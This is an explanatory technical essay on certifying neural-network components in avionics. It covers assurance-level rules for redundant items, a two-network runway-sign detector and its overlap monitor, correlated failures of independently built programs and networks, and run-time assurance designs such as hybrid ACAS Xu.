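ARP4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, sets out how a function's assurance level determines the levels of its items. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008), presented at an FAA conference, explains a draft of the rules. For each failure condition, engineers list the items whose malfunction could contribute to it. An item that can cause the failure alone takes the full level. If two independent items would both have to malfunction, the engineers have two options for assigning their levels.

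| Failure condition | One item alone | Two items, option 1 | Two items, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, and at least C | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B, and at least D | C and C |
| Major | C | C, and the level that the second item's own errors require | D and D |

The runway-sign system is based on the last cell of the table. Two Level D networks could not support the team's planned version for fully autonomous taxiing, which would need Level A or B. Engineers also may not apply the table repeatedly to build a Level A function from four Level C items. The lower levels apply only to the items, so a Level A function made of two Level B items must still be developed and integrated at Level A. By the same logic, the sign function as a whole stays at Level C.

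Beland distinguishes two kinds of independence. Items with functional independence do different jobs under different requirements, so a mistake in one set of requirements does not affect both. Items with design independence may do the same job but have different designs, which protects against errors in the hardware, software, programming language or design tools. The two sign networks have only design independence. Under the draft rules this is enough for the lower item levels, but it does not protect against faults in the shared requirements. For example, the data requirements do not include images of distant signs, and this gap affects both networks.

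The developer must substantiate any claim of independence and look for causes that could make both items fail. Beland adds that the rules are "not intended to be endorsement of n-version programming", in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system compares their outputs.

EASA is stricter about learning. Issue 2 of its concept paper allows no reduction in level for items within ML constituents until there is more experience, and makes no exception for redundancy. EASA's concern about lack of experience would still apply if an applicant argued that each network is a separate constituent that started at Level D, so that nobody reduced anything. Beland does call "reduction" a misnomer for this reason, but the argument changes only the wording. The FAA has been cautious too. Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude network was only one part of the software, but according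 to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company got no relief on that basis.

### The runway-sign system

The system's requirements call for two networks that differ in almost everything except their task.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers that process the image | 19 (DarkNet-19) | 50 (ResNet50) |
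| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks, and the team kept the two sets of images in separate repositories to prevent images from one set getting into the other. The requirements also include different electronic hardware, but the team tested only the models.

The two networks still have some things in common. Both receive the same camera image, so dirt on the lens affects both. Their datasets follow the same list of airports and weather conditions. Developers often start DarkNet-19 and ResNet50 from weights trained on ImageNet, and if the team did so, both networks also learned from the same large set of photographs.

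The monitor divides the area shared by the two networks' boxes by the total area the boxes cover. If this overlap is at least 0.32 and both networks report the same class of sign, the monitor passes on YOLOv2's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The threshold is loose, because two equal boxes can be half their width apart and still meet it. When one box is shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, the overlap is (1 − d)/(1 + d), which falls to 0.32 when d is about 0.52.

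Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold from the overlaps they measured on test images. They fitted a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α = 5.88 and β = 3.01. Its mean and standard deviation are

mean = α / (α + β) = 0.66

standard deviation = √( αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)] ) = 0.15

The published standard deviation of 0.54 must be a mistake, because a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. On the fitted curve, 1.8% of overlaps fall below the monitor's threshold of 0.32, so the monitor would block about 2% of outputs, well within the team's target of 95% availability. A threshold of 0.39 would also have met the target. If the distribution were normal, as the study's conclusion describes it, and had the published standard deviation of 0.54, the monitor would block about a quarter of outputs.

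The real share of blocked outputs is probably higher than 2%, because the monitor also blocks an output when the networks report different classes or only one of them finds the sign. The test images all came from FlightGear, the simulator that produced YOLOv2's training data, and the overlap may be different on real images. If the blocked outputs all concern the same signs, which the 2% figure doesn't rule out, the system could be unavailable at one sign in fifty.

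The team set the threshold to keep the monitor from interrupting the system too often. It did not measure how many wrong outputs the monitor stops or how often the two networks are wrong at the same time, and the safety argument depends on both measurements.

### How often both networks are wrong

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of images on which each network is wrong, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if images that mislead one network tend to mislead the other. The share of images on which both are wrong is

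P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

This share cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the networks cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is. If they are wrong on 1% and 2% of images, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 1 image in 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.16% | 1 in 630 |
| 0.58 | 0.83% | 1 in 120 |
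| 0.70, the highest possible here | 1% | 1 in 100 |

A monitor can still catch a shared error if the two wrong outputs differ, but in the runway-sign system they rarely would. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* lists only two classes for the network to report, mandatory signs and information signs, so if both networks get the class wrong, they give the same wrong class. If both take a red truck for a sign, their boxes will probably overlap. If both miss a sign, the monitor has nothing to compare, and the crew gets neither a warning nor an invalid flag.

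For the choice between two classes, developers can calculate the shared errors from the disagreement rate D, the share of images on which the networks give different answers:

P(both wrong) = (p₁ + p₂ − D) / 2

If two networks' error rates stay the same, the more often the networks agree, the more often they are wrong together. For example, with error rates of 1% and 2%, networks that disagree on 2.96% of images are both wrong on 0.02%, while networks that disagree on 1% are both wrong on 1%.

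To measure how often both networks are wrong together, the team would have to run them on the same labelled images, preferably real ones that neither simulator produced. This test is easy to run, but a small set of images gives only weak evidence. If the networks were never wrong together on 552 independent images, the true rate of shared errors could still be as high as 0.54%, at 95% confidence.

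### Programs and networks that fail together

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with students at two American universities. The students wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

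Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, there would have been only about 126 shared failures.

The number of shared failures varied widely between pairs. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that made version 8 fail, although less than one shared failure would be expected if the two failed independently. That pair reached the upper limit in the formula. Versions 6 and 22 failed 1,149 and 9,656 times but shared only 15 failures, close to the 11 expected by chance. Separate development can therefore work very well or not at all, and nobody could have known beforehand how well a given pair would work.

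The shared failures came more from the problem than from the programmers' backgrounds, because versions from different universities also failed together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Some supporters of n-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They warned that the method may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures, but they did not reject it.

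Neural networks can also fail together, because the same images can be difficult for each of them to classify. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test ...?*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects. In some pairs, both networks had the same training data, design and method for setting the starting weights. In others, all three differed. The last two columns below apply the formula to the paper's averages.

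| Task and pair | Error rate of each network | Correlation | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong at this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, all the same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters, all different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Objects, all the same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 7.7% | 22% |
| Objects, all different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 11% | 26% |

Changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference to the correlation, while separate training data lowered it noticeably. But the networks trained on separate data were less accurate, so they were wrong together just as often on letters and more often on objects. Developers can avoid this loss of accuracy by collecting a full second dataset, as Dmitriev and colleagues did with X-Plane, instead of dividing one.

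The correlation was weakest, at around 0.25, on the images the networks were least certain about, and close to 1 on those they were most confident about. Some of these confident shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. The rest are the worst kind for a monitor, because neither comparing the networks' outputs nor applying a confidence threshold would reveal them.

Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how much data it takes to demonstrate independence. Suppose both networks may be wrong together on at most 1 image in 100,000. A direct test needs about 300,000 labelled images without a shared error. If the developer may assume independence, they only have to show that each network's error rate is below 0.32%, which takes about 1,200 images without an error. But showing that the correlation is low enough to justify this assumption takes about 270,000 images, almost as many as the direct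 test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reject the assumption for life-critical software, because experiments cannot confirm independence there and the other arguments for it are too weak, though at Level C the direct test is at least possible.

These networks were much smaller than the sign detectors, so the correlations may not carry over. Some evidence suggests that the two families of detector make different mistakes. *You Only Look Once* (2015) compares the first YOLO with Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. Most of YOLO's errors were boxes in the wrong place. Fast R-CNN placed its boxes better but was almost three times as likely to report an object where there was only background. This supports the team's choice of designs, but the two detectors could still miss the same snow-covered sign.

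*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines a measure that an applicant could use. For each image, testers calculate the share of outputs that all the detectors get wrong. They average this share over the test set and subtract it from 1. The result is what an ideal combination of the detectors could achieve. A monitor that only compares two outputs does worse, because it cannot identify the correct one when they differ and has to block both.

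### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check the operating conditions or the input image. Under objective DA-02, EASA asks for requirements on monitoring the ODD and detecting unfamiliar inputs. An ODD monitor uses ordinary sensors and code to check named conditions, such as visibility or time of day. A detector for unfamiliar inputs analyses the image itself and may detect a condition nobody listed, such as wildfire smoke.

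Each detector has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and lowering one raises the other. Suppose a detector scores each image for unfamiliarity, and the scores average 0 for normal images and 3 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With an alarm threshold of 2, it misses 16% of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 2.3% of normal ones. At ten frames a second, that is about 14 false alarms a minute. Raising the threshold to 3 reduces false alarms to fewer than one a minute but misses half of the unfamiliar images.

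A detector for untested conditions can help even if it misses some. In the earlier calculation, one flight hour in 1,000 took place in conditions that nobody had tested, and the total error rate could reach 0.12%. If the detector recognises 90% of those conditions and the system ignores the network whenever it does, the maximum error rate falls to 0.03%. However, developers can measure the detection rate only on unfamiliar conditions they have thought of.

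The tests of ADIMA, the prototype that identifies LEDs, show how limited such evidence can be. Its autoencoder rejected all 20 motors, but with so few tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to motors, and the autoencoder accepted the unexpected type of green LED.

The network can also handle an unfamiliar image correctly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore trains a monitor on the failures of one detector, a version of YOLOv8 that looks for people. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses anyone in it, so an ordinary photograph can be unsafe and a cartoon safe. These labels are closer to what a safety assessment needs, but they apply only to that detector. If the developers retrain it, it will fail on other images, and they have to label the data again. The monitor is also a learned component, so its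 errors need the same kind of evidence as the detector's.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance aims to make the system safe whatever the network does. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes such an architecture. As He and Schumann explain it, the system treats the network's output as untrusted at all times. A separately certified monitor, built as conventional software, checks the system's behaviour in flight. If the monitor finds a problem, a switch transfers control to a trusted fallback function, which may be less capable.

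For an aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway, the fallback could be to brake. Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide and the aircraft rolls at 10 metres per second. If the network steers it 10 degrees off course, it drifts sideways at 1.7 metres per second. If switching and stopping take five seconds, it drifts at most another 8.7 metres. A monitor that measures position by satellite to within 3 metres therefore has to take over when the measured distance from the centreline reaches 10.8 metres (22.5 − 8.7 − 3). The monitor needs a position measurement that is independent of the network's camera, but the calculation doesn't require knowing how the network works or how often it fails. Frequent failures would still make the aircraft stop too often.

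He and Schumann extend the architecture so that the monitor can also choose between two networks. One of their example rules switches to the second network if that network has been inactive for 20 seconds, the time is after 11 o'clock, and the image has been blurred for at least 10 seconds. The delays keep the system from switching back and forth.

The monitor can establish that the image is blurred and that it is after 11 o'clock, but the safety of the second network in those conditions is only a prediction from simulator runs. The paper's claim that the monitor assures the safe performance of the network it selects is therefore too strong.

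Run-time assurance also needs a safe alternative. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and one on approach can usually climb away, but just before touchdown there may not be time to do so. A warning system such as the sign detector can alert the crew that it is not working, but this helps only if they are still watching for signs themselves.

### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

For ACAS Xu, the fallback can be the original table that the networks replace. In the hybrid design, developers divide the networks' input range into boxes before flight. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network gives only advice the table also gives there. If the proof fails, they can divide the box further and try again. They keep the table's entries for every box that remains unproved.

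In flight, simple code determines which box the current encounter is in. The system uses the network in proved boxes and the table in all others. The developers don't have to understand why the network's advice differs from the table's in some boxes, because the aircraft never uses the network there.

Keeping part of the table uses memory, which the networks were meant to save. If 5% of the 2-gigabyte table had to stay, the system would need about 100 megabytes, plus a list of the boxes. If 40% had to stay, most of the benefit would be lost. Some boxes will always remain, because the network and the table never change from "weak left" to "clear of conflict" at exactly the same point.

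The design guarantees only that the network agrees with the table. If a sensor reports the wrong distance to the intruder, the system selects the wrong box and may give dangerous advice, whether from the network or the table. The design also cannot work for the sign detector, because there are millions of possible images and no table of correct answers.

### What a monitor must know

Critics can fairly object that these arrangements avoid the original problem. Level C adds objectives that reveal what is inside an item, and using two Level D networks avoids those objectives without improving anyone's understanding of either network.

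The usual reply is that aviation has always assured whole systems. In *AC 25 1309 1A*, an older edition of its safety guidance, the FAA lists redundancy and isolation among the techniques of fail-safe design and expects designers to combine several. Knight and Leveson mention a software precedent in the Airbus A310, where two programs on different processors control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ too much for a set time, the system disconnects, and the crew can continue the flight and land with backup procedures.

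Whether the reply is convincing depends on what the monitor's designers have to know about the network.

| Arrangement | What its designers must know about the network |
|---|---|
| Position limit and trusted fallback | How far a wrong output can move the aircraft before the fallback takes over |
| Hybrid ACAS Xu | For which inputs a proof exists |
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | That the network performs well on everything the detector accepts |
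| Switch between two networks | Where each network fails |
| Comparison of two networks | How often both make the same error |

The reply is strong for the first two arrangements, because their safety doesn't depend on what the network learned. It is weaker for the other three, because whether two networks rarely make the same error depends on what both have learned, and training can give both the same unrequested behaviour. If red trucks mislead both networks into reporting a sign, the monitor passes on the false sign as confirmed. The developers still have to search for such behaviour or measure the shared errors directly.

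An airport map combined with satellite positioning may be a better second channel for the sign detector than another network. It would be wrong when the map is out of date or the position is inaccurate, and neither has much to do with the things that might mislead the network, such as fog, dirt on the lens or the colour of a truck. The map would not include temporary signs, so the two channels would sometimes disagree when the network is right. But engineers could examine the map channel with conventional methods, and they would have much better reason to expect that it and the network will rarely fail together.
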